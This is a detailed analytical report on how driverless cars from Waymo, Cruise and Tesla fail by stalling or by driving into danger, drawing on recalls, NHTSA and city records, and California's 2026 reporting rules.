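Suppose a company's assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. During a power cut, requests rise to 45 a minute. The queue then grows by five cars a minute, so after 40 minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes. At 60 requests a minute, the queue would reach 200 cars in ten minutes. These figures are invented, but in any fleet that shares a limited number of assistants, a queue will grow whenever requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer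 them.

Waiting cars also create more requests. Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Smith had also noticed that automated driving companies often lack good ways to rank and assign requests when there are too many. Delays can then grow longer than the staff shortage alone would cause.

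The backlog spread to Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had a similar problem on a smaller scale on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls without getting an effective response.

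Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo manager told city officials that cars at dark signals in such a region no longer need to contact an assistant (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

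These changes address the cause of the December backlog. An earthquake could leave rubble, close streets and knock out the mobile network at the same time, and marking a region as blacked out would not resolve most of the resulting requests to remote assistants. Waymo also declined to tell the officials how many cars it has for each assistant, so outsiders cannot estimate how large a surge in requests its system could handle.

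The jams also raised doubts about what counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for what qualifies. In his view, a car that pauses in an active lane while it waits for help, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 rather than level 4. But level 3 requires a person who is ready to take over, and nobody in these cars was.

### Blocked ambulances and fire engines

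Robotaxis were getting in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco long before the power cut. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City & County of San Francisco, August 2023) counted almost 600 reports of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly since the services began, and about 50 written fire department reports of interference that year. The city believed the reports covered only a fraction of the unexpected stops, because Cruise and Waymo did not disclose their own counts.

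SFMTA describes three cases from the day of the power cut. A Waymo car was blocking traffic when the first firefighters arrived at the burning substation, and they had to move it to make room for the units behind them. A second car delayed an ambulance that dispatchers had sent at 5:14 pm. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A third car blocked a street in Chinatown and held up a unit on its way to a building fire. The dispatcher was still on hold ten minutes after first calling Waymo about that car.

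SFMTA did not report whether these delays made anyone's injuries or the fires worse. It counted 42 incidents with automated cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked buses or other transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides, because ending the service did not immediately clear the streets.

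The figures are probably too low, because the city's staff were busy with other work. The fire department received 58 percent more calls than on an average day. A disaster therefore means more stalled cars and more ambulances and fire engines that need to get past them.

Single cars block emergency vehicles on ordinary days too. Futurism reported that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026. AI Directory mentions a delay of about two minutes in Austin, probably in the same incident. It also reports that San Francisco's fire chief complained that Waymo cars frequently blocked fire station exits, and that Austin police said the cars often ignored officers' hand signals. In these cases, the car may have detected the people and vehicles around it but not understood what they needed it to do.

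When a car blocks an emergency scene, firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, and finally move it themselves if the company releases control. At a hearing the day after the Austin shooting, one San Francisco supervisor objected that "our first responders should not be AAA roadside assistance". Waymo's representatives agreed that the city's crews were doing too much of this work.

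### The floods of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets across San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Other drivers had to steer around it through deeper water, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (Slashdot, 2026).

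One passenger spent an hour and a half in a Waymo that pulled over about ten times, and eventually he could no longer reach the company's support staff. Another passenger's car stopped at an intersection, and three specialists took half an hour to get it into the right-hand lane.

Stopping at the edge of floodwater is often the right decision, because driving into it can be much worse. That morning, firefighters rescued two people whose cars were stranded in the water elsewhere in the city. A camera or lidar can measure the surface of a puddle but cannot easily measure its depth. The car on Oak Street probably could not distinguish shallow water from dangerous water, though Waymo has not explained why it stopped. Human drivers could judge the depth by watching other cars go through.

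Waymo reduced its fleet before the storm and paused service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). By then, several cars were already stuck. The changes made after the power cut helped little because the cars had to judge water rather than dark traffic lights.

Some stalls have causes unrelated to perception. In July 2026, Waymo cars blocked traffic because their batteries were dead. This was a failure of charging and fleet management, which better sensors or neural networks would not have prevented.

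### Stopping in a lane, at the kerb and on a freeway

A car that stops in a city lane blocks it, but approaching drivers usually have time to react. At 40 km/h, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needs about 24 metres to stop. In its investigation of Cruise, NHTSA found that none of the incidents it reviewed involving immobilised cars had led to a crash or an injury. It concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the car stands and how visible it is, for example through hazard lights that come on automatically.

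A car stopped at the kerb is mostly out of the way, unless it blocks a hydrant, a bus stop or the exit of a fire station. But to get there, the car must find a free space, check for cyclists along the edge of the road and cross any lane in between. If it is stopping because its perception has become unreliable, it has to do all of this using that same perception.

A freeway lane is the worst place to stop. At 108 km/h, an approaching driver needs about 100 metres to stop, and a car at that speed carries seven times as much energy as one at 40 km/h. Some approaching cars will be using adaptive cruise control, and older versions do not respond to stationary vehicles. The shoulder is safer if there is one, but a car in the left-hand lane may have to cross several lanes of fast traffic to reach it.

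There is little public evidence about how robotaxis handle breakdowns on freeways. Waymo suspended its freeway rides in November 2026 for a different reason, after California banned its driverless cars from freeways because some had driven into construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

### The Cruise car that stopped and then moved

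On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco started crossing a street against the signal. She walked across the lane of a driverless Cruise car and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her, and the impact threw her in front of the Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the seconds that followed from reports that Cruise commissioned.

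The Cruise car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, but it stopped tracking her reliably two seconds before hitting her. She entered its lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car could have avoided her by braking at that moment. Its software sent the braking command half a second later, in response to an object it had not identified, and the car struck her at 30 km/h. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

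The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software decided whether to stay put or pull over out of traffic partly based on where the impact was. It mistook this collision for a side impact and started to pull over, dragging the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

The car stopped again because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car's body hid much of her from the lidar. She survived with severe injuries.

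Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which, as Koopman points out, is not necessarily the least risky option. Staying where it was would have required no further perception, but to pull over safely, the car had to detect what was around it and beneath it when its sensors were poorly placed to detect either.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 16 to 160 million kilometres. It recalled 950 copies of the software and changed it so that the car would have remained stationary. NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty because two of the company's crash reports had left out the dragging.

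Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over, so they could not have prevented the second movement. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging if the car had waited for remote confirmation before moving.

Two years later, waiting for remote confirmation also left cars stopped throughout San Francisco's intersections. Waiting is more practical after a pedestrian crash, because a fleet seldom hits a pedestrian and hundreds of its cars will not do so within the same hour, so remote assistants can look at each crash carefully. Dark traffic signals, however, affect every car in a district at once. A rule that makes a car wait for a human therefore works best for events that are rare, serious and unrelated to one another.

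### When stopping is the right default

A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so slowing from 40 to 20 km/h removes three-quarters of the energy it would bring to a collision. A stopped car cannot run into anyone. Stopping also gives an assistant time to look at the camera images, and a crew can come if the assistant cannot resolve the problem. Unlike an injury, a needless stop can be reversed, as more than 96 percent of the long stops during the power cut were.

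The record mostly supports this argument. NHTSA found no injuries in the immobilisations it reviewed, and San Francisco's account of the power cut lists delays and diverted staff but no collisions. However, someone could still die because an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and counts of robotaxi crashes would not include that death.

The braking rule from the previous section treats the harm of a needless stop as fixed, which is reasonable at the moment of braking if nobody is close behind. But the harm of standing in a lane grows with every minute, and grows faster when other cars from the fleet are blocking the ways around, so staying stopped can be a mistake even when the car was right to stop.

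Stopping is a good default on a slow street when there is room behind the car, other traffic can get around it, its connection to a remote assistant works and few other cars have the same problem, but it is a poor default in a freeway lane, on a fire engine's route or during an evacuation. SFMTA has asked regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test those plans with the city.

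A company can also take its cars off the road before they run into trouble. Waymo agreed to pause its San Francisco service from 23 November, before the next heavy rain arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). This prevents stalls only when someone can foresee the trouble, so it can work for a storm but not for an earthquake. It also leaves passengers without transport, which matters more as cities rely more on robotaxis. Smith and another law professor, Matthew Wansley, have called for emergency planning that covers this dependence as well as blocked roads and overwhelmed assistants.

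## When do driverless cars keep moving into danger?

From December 2025 to November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls because its cars kept driving, or started moving again, when they should have stopped or stayed out of an area. In at least three of the five, the software had already detected the hazard.

Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, it usually carries out a recall by changing the software or restricting where and when the cars may drive, without bringing them into a workshop. It also has to file a report with NHTSA, and these reports are the most detailed public accounts of such failures. However, Waymo left the cause field blank in its reports on school buses, floodwater and construction zones, so readers have to infer the cause from the defect description and timeline. The reports also cover only the United States, so they don't show how often robotaxis elsewhere, such as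 in China, make the same mistakes.

| Case | What the software perceived | What the car did | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The bus, and wrongly that the car was in its way | Slowed or stopped, then drove past | Prediction and priorities |
| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | Possibly a school bus with active signals | Stopped, asked for help, drove past | A remote assistant's wrong answer |
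| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Not the closure | Drove into construction zones | Seeing |
| Floodwater, April 2026 | Water that might be impassable | Slowed and drove in | Deciding |
| Closed lane in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Unclear | Drove between the cones | Seeing, deciding or both |
| Officer directing traffic, 2026 | The officer's signals, until something hid the officer | Obeyed, then failed to stay stopped | Probably both |

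### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 64 km/h. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The company describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

The car detected the floodwater, so better sensors would not have prevented the failure. Its mistake was to respond by only slowing down, as it would for a possible pedestrian. Slowing is sensible in that case, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control.

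Under the braking rule, slowing down but driving on is a poor compromise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance the water is impassable, and that driving into impassable water is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. If a needless stop counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 20 for driving in at normal speed, 18 if slowing down removes a tenth of the harm, and 0.8 for stopping. Stopping is better unless the car's estimated chance of getting through is close to 100 percent or a stop is itself very dangerous.

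Waymo has not explained why the defect affected only faster roads. One possible reason is that stopping in fast traffic carries more risk, so the planner needs stronger evidence before stopping.

On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. These restrictions made the cars encounter flooding less often but did not change how they would respond to it. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. In a letter that May, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

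A Waymo car stopped in front of water on Oak Street in November, but Oak Street is a city street and the recall concerns faster roads, so the stop does not show that Waymo has fixed the defect.

### Freeway construction zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars did not recognise the signs. Road crews had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have kept the cars away even if they missed the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures.

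On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

The cars probably detected the cones as objects, since they drove between them, but the software may have lacked the information that a row of cones closes a lane. This is a perception error if perception includes identifying which lanes are open. If perception only has to list objects, the list may have been complete, and the error would then be in the car's decision-making.

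Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble began near a merge, where "the lanes were kind of all merging". This fits Waymo's second explanation. A planner avoiding merging traffic could have treated the closed lane as free space because no vehicles were moving in it. But one passenger's account is not enough to establish what the software prioritized.

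Seven cars making the same mistake on one day is also a common-cause failure, and one flaw can affect a growing number of Waymo cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covered 444 vehicles, and each of the two recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and on 8 June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. In a statement to Quartz (2026), it called the problem "an area of improvement". The remedy addressed both explanations. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote assistants help more. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

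### The closures after the June fix

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). The closure was near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

The next day, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, for example while a crew clears debris ahead. Rivers (2026) writes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way there too.

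The car probably detected the police vehicles, since it tried to go around them. But no sign or cone marked the road as closed, and the shoulder looked empty. The software needed to infer from the police cars' movements that nobody should pass. Hogan argues that driving is partly social behaviour, and that unwritten arrangements like this were always going to be the hard part for robotaxis. A map of planned closures could have prevented the Phoenix incidents, but it would not show a roadblock that police set up on the spot.

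On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both paid rides and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones" and called the freeway operation an imminent hazard to public safety. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. It may still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and Paoletto reports that it plans to.

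Waymo then paused all freeway driving, affecting the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall (26E086) over closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, and says Waymo's only remedy so far was to keep the cars off freeways.

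The June update did not solve the problem, since there were eleven incidents in 40 days, but it may have had some effect. The June recall describes 13 incidents from April and May, but Waymo has more cars now and may have driven many more freeway kilometres in the autumn. Without the distances driven in each period, nobody outside the company can tell how the incident rate changed. The later recall also concerns closed lanes in general, which may include closures outside construction zones.

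### An officer who disappears from view

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November because its cars did not always stay stopped at intersections where a person was directing traffic. According to the Reuters story in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The company had finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

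The car recognized the hand signal, which is hard for software, but then failed to keep following it. A human driver told to wait keeps waiting when a bus passes between her and the officer. Software that makes a new decision many times a second has to store the instruction and a rule for when it ends, because a passing bus would cancel an instruction that lasts only while the officer is visible.

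Uber's test car also lost useful information in 2018, when its software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Waymo has not said how its software stores instructions, so this explanation of its car's collision is an inference.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

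Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives an unusually clear account of what happened inside the software. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The failure then took four steps:

1. The car detected the school bus and began to yield to it.
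2. The new prediction method led the software to conclude that the car might be in the way of the bus, or of another priority vehicle.
3. The software gave clearing the way a higher priority than staying stopped.
4. The car drove on while the lights were flashing or the stop arm was out.

The instruction not to block priority vehicles was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. It became dangerous only when the prediction software started giving it wrong predictions. This regression would have been hard to find by testing the prediction software alone, since its average accuracy may well have improved.

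The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 8 km/h and then drove on. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October, it described another incident, in which a car stopped and then drove around the front of the bus. The car passed close to students getting off, then passed the extended stop arm on the other side of the bus.

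Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed software that no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the affected period.

NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week at the time, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.9 million kilometres. Most of those kilometres were nowhere near a stopped school bus, so the share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally would be more informative. Waymo's filing does not include that figure.

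### Why incidents continued after the fix

Waymo announced the school-bus recall in early December 2025. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes a company statement that it believed the November updates had meaningfully improved performance. By the time of the announcement, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo vehicles passing stopped buses and had asked the company to stop driving at certain times. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to.

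In a later incident, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

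Changing the software's priorities would not have prevented this, because it had stopped the car correctly and sent the assistant the right question. The assistant gave the wrong answer, and the software followed it regardless of what the car's cameras showed. A safer design might keep the car stopped if its detector still gave a high probability of an extended stop arm, despite the assistant's answer, but this would also leave the car stopped in the road more often when the detector was wrong. The June remedy for construction zones also relied partly on remote assistance, so it has the same weakness.

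Four vehicles passed the bus that morning before the Waymo did, and one passed after it. The Waymo was the first to stop, but it still broke the law, as did at least four drivers who apparently never stopped.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy works, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. These incidents do not necessarily share the original cause, since the January case had a different one and later software releases may have introduced others.

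The timing alone is weak evidence that the fix failed. About eight weeks passed between the first known event and 17 November 2025, the completion date given in The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Roughly 35 school weeks then passed before the query opened. If the fix had cut the weekly number of incidents by three-quarters, slightly more than half of all incidents would still have come afterwards. But a remedied defect should cause few incidents or none, and a large reduction would still leave children at risk. NHTSA opened the query to determine what caused the later cases.

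### Incidents with a less certain cause

Two older Waymo recalls concern objects that don't move. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles that could hit poles. These had software from before 29 May 2024 and a map from before 4 June, so the remedy evidently changed both. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the recall over gates and chains, covers 1,212 vehicles with software from before 7 November 2024. Waymo filed it in May 2025, six months after releasing the newer software.

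These problems differ from the school-bus failure because a pole doesn't move, so the software doesn't have to predict its motion. The software either missed the object, classified it as harmless, or planned a path too close to it. A chain across a driveway is hard to detect because it is thin. A pole is easy to detect but can stand right at the edge of where a car may drive, and the planner uses the map to locate that edge.

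On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school while parents were dropping off their children. NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and that Waymo reported minor injuries. The NTSB is also investigating.

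No sensor on the car could see through the SUV, so the car may have detected the child as early as possible. As in the delivery van example, the remaining question is whether the car was going too fast. The children, the crossing guard and the parked vehicles were all reasons to slow down before anyone stepped out. If the car was going too fast for those conditions, the error was in decision-making rather than perception.

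NHTSA is investigating traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving separately from its case on poor visibility. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports 58 incidents, including some in which cars ran red lights or crossed into opposing lanes. Tesla has received several extensions of the deadline for handing over data.

It is unclear whether perception or decision-making failed in these cars. A car can run a red light because it missed the light, because it read the signal for the next lane, or because its planner gave the light too little weight. Tesla's software is an end-to-end system, so there may be no intermediate record showing which one failed. A human was supposed to be supervising each car, so the 58 incidents are mistakes that the driver did not prevent. The software may have made many more that drivers corrected.

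### What the absence of collisions shows

Waymo has pointed out that its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt in the closed freeway lanes. It says there were also no collisions in the school-bus cases covered by the December recall, and it argues that the cars' sensors and ability to avoid people were working normally while the cars passed the buses. Hogan likewise expects a Waymo car to usually avoid hitting anyone beyond a police roadblock.

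This argument is reasonable, because a car that wrongly enters a closed lane would have to make a second mistake to hit a worker. But the two mistakes may not be independent. A construction zone contains unusual vehicles, odd lane markings and people in unexpected places, and a network that did not recognise the zone may also be worse at recognising what is in it. A worker can also step out from behind a truck when a car travelling at freeway speed is much too close to stop.

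Eleven incidents are also too few to show that the risk is low. Suppose each drive into a closed lane has a chance q of ending in a collision, and the incidents are independent. The chance of 11 in a row without a collision is then (1 − q)¹¹, which stays above 5 percent as long as q is below about 24 percent. Eleven harmless incidents are therefore compatible with a collision rate of almost one in four. The true risk is probably much lower, but showing that requires other evidence about how well the cars avoid people.

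Waymo also says that its technology outperforms comparable human drivers and greatly reduces crashes with injuries. That can be true of the fleet as a whole even if its cars are worse than people at handling closed lanes. Regulators have to consider both the overall record and the handling of closed lanes, since a construction worker bears the risk from closed-lane errors but gets little of the benefit from fewer crashes on other roads.

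### Does tuning cars to hesitate less cause these failures?

Cars that stop too often annoy passengers, block buses and bring complaints from cities, so companies have good reasons to make them hesitate less. But raising the threshold for stopping also makes the cars drive into danger more often, so some of the failures above plausibly came from deliberate tuning.

The most direct test would be to replay the same recorded scenes through two versions of the software that differ only in how readily the car stops. If the more assertive version enters more closed lanes and passes more school buses, that difference is a cause. Only the companies can run this test.

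A weaker test would compare software releases on the road. After a release meant to reduce hesitation, needless stops per kilometre should fall and drives into danger should rise. Waymo made such a change after the San Francisco power cut, when it stopped requiring cars in a marked blackout area to contact an assistant at dark traffic signals. Comparing its cars' behaviour at dark signals before and after the change would be informative, especially if Waymo published the number of near misses.

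The school-bus filing is the only direct evidence, and it partly supports the suggestion. The cars drove past the buses because of a feature meant to keep them from getting in the way, so a rule against blocking others can cause hazardous motion. But the feature predates the failures, and Waymo attributes the change in behaviour to the new prediction method. The filing doesn't indicate that the company had decided to make its cars more assertive.

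The other recalls provide even weaker evidence. Slowing down but still driving into floodwater looks like a reluctance to stop, but that recall covers software going back to March 2022, so it does not point to a recent change. The construction-zone recall goes back to the same date, and one of Waymo's explanations is that the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, which is misplaced caution rather than impatience. Both date ranges may include every software version before the remedy, so later tuning could still have made an old weakness worse.

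If a shift in one threshold for stopping explained most of these failures, needless stops should have become rarer as drives into danger became more common. In November 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes and also got stuck on flooded city streets. The threshold can differ between the two kinds of road, and a few incidents are weak evidence about rates. Still, both problems occurring in the same month suggests that the software often can't tell which situations call for stopping, and changing how readily it stops would not fix that.

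## Do failures tend toward stopping or toward collision?

Recorded failures are more often stops than collisions. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops in 11 hours, though some were ordinary waits in traffic. Through June 2026, the company's cars had about 180 crashes with a reported injury in all their driverless driving on city streets. But there is no public record of both kinds of failure counted the same way, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the true ratio.

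### What each record counts

| Record | What creates an entry | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | A collision with automation engaged within 30 seconds of it | Stops and near misses without a collision |
| Recalls | A safety defect that the company or NHTSA identifies | How often the defect shows itself |
| Test-driver takeovers | The end of automated mode during testing | Paid robotaxi rides, and what the car would have done next |
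| City and emergency logs | A call or a crew's written report | Every stop that nobody reports |

Suppose a car brakes hard for a shadow. The company may have to send NHTSA a report if a van hits the car from behind, but not if the van stops in time. There is also no public record when a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then jumps back.

The number of crash reports depends on both how often a failure happens and how often it ends in a collision. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 in 1,000 needless hard stops leads to a crash, compared with 1 in 10 cases of driving into danger. If the two failures produced equal numbers of crash reports, needless stops would be 100 times as common as driving into danger. No public source gives either probability.

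NHTSA has required the crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. At first, companies had to report almost any contact, however slight. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on driverless cars and supervised prototypes up to the end of 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would not have reported about 78 percent of the 736 crashes to the police. In June 2025, NHTSA introduced property-damage thresholds for reporting, so raw counts from before and after that date are not comparable.

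City logs miss stops because, as San Francisco officials said in 2023, few people are out late at night to notice a stalled car, and many would not think to call 911 about one. The state's DMV knew of such stops only from social media and the news, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

### What California now requires

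Under rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026, companies must report every time a driverless car is immobilised. Each report gives the road's speed limit, how many minutes the car stood there, and what the company tried before a human drove it away. It also records whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars were immobilised at once. Data on simultaneous immobilisations would help identify failures with a common cause.

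The rule leaves out many long stops, because a car that waits half an hour for a remote assistant's answer and then drives on does not count as immobilised. It would have covered only about 4 percent of the long stops during the power cut.

Companies must also report hard braking if the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (11 km/h). They have to give the location, the speed lost and the type of object the software perceived. But the rule covers only cars with a testing permit, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h). Robotaxis with paying passengers run under a deployment permit, so a needless hard stop during a paid ride goes unreported. The 35 mph minimum also excludes most of the streets where crashes happen. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 68 percent were on roads with a limit of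 25 mph (40 km/h) or less.

An earlier draft of the regulations would have required companies to explain what caused each braking event. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped this requirement because collecting the explanations by hand would be a burden, and that it can still ask about particular incidents. Without an explanation, the DMV will learn that a car braked for a "pedestrian" but not whether there was one.

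California has also stopped collecting the takeover reports that researchers had used for a decade. The DMV argued that the reports mixed safety problems with routine and precautionary takeovers, and the industry opposed extending them. Companies now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, which the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. It is unclear whether missing a pedestrian would count, since the software may be working as built. Fu and colleagues attributed five times as many of the 2021 takeovers to insufficiencies of this kind as to faults, so the new rule could lose most of the information about perception.

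No dedicated report exists for a driverless car that drives into danger without hitting anything. The closest equivalent is a notice that California police can now issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but an officer has to be there to see the violation. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

### Waymo's crashes by type

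Waymo publishes the number of crashes its driverless cars have had, next to the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June 2026 that distance was 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres), all on surface streets. These are the main types of crash with a reported injury:

| Crash type | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
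|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's cars have about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as expected of human drivers, the smallest reduction for any crash type. All other injury crashes together fell by about 89 percent. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected of human drivers.

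The table does not show who hit whom, but the size of the reduction allows a rough inference. An ordinary rear-end crash has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck, so human drivers' 169 crashes would split into roughly 85 of each. A fleet that never ran into the vehicle ahead, but was hit from behind as often as human drivers are, would have about 85 crashes, and Waymo had 88. If Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead in only a few of those, other vehicles hit them from behind about as often as they hit human drivers.

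The airbag figures also suggest that Waymo's cars are mostly hit by other vehicles. When a human driver is in a crash in which any airbag deploys, one deploys in that driver's vehicle about two-thirds of the time. For Waymo's cars, the rate is about one-sixth. Front airbags respond to frontal impacts, so they usually deploy in the striking vehicle. Part of the difference may instead arise because many of Waymo's cars were empty, and some airbags do not deploy for an empty seat.

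Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police records do not count such vehicles either. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also leaves out some of the harm that stopping can cause. If a cyclist falls while avoiding a robotaxi that braked unnecessarily, or two drivers collide while steering around a stalled one, the crash does not appear in the table.

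### Who hit whom

Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions that companies file with each crash. Their study covered the 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars through 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported to police. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead twice and was hit from behind 13 times. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

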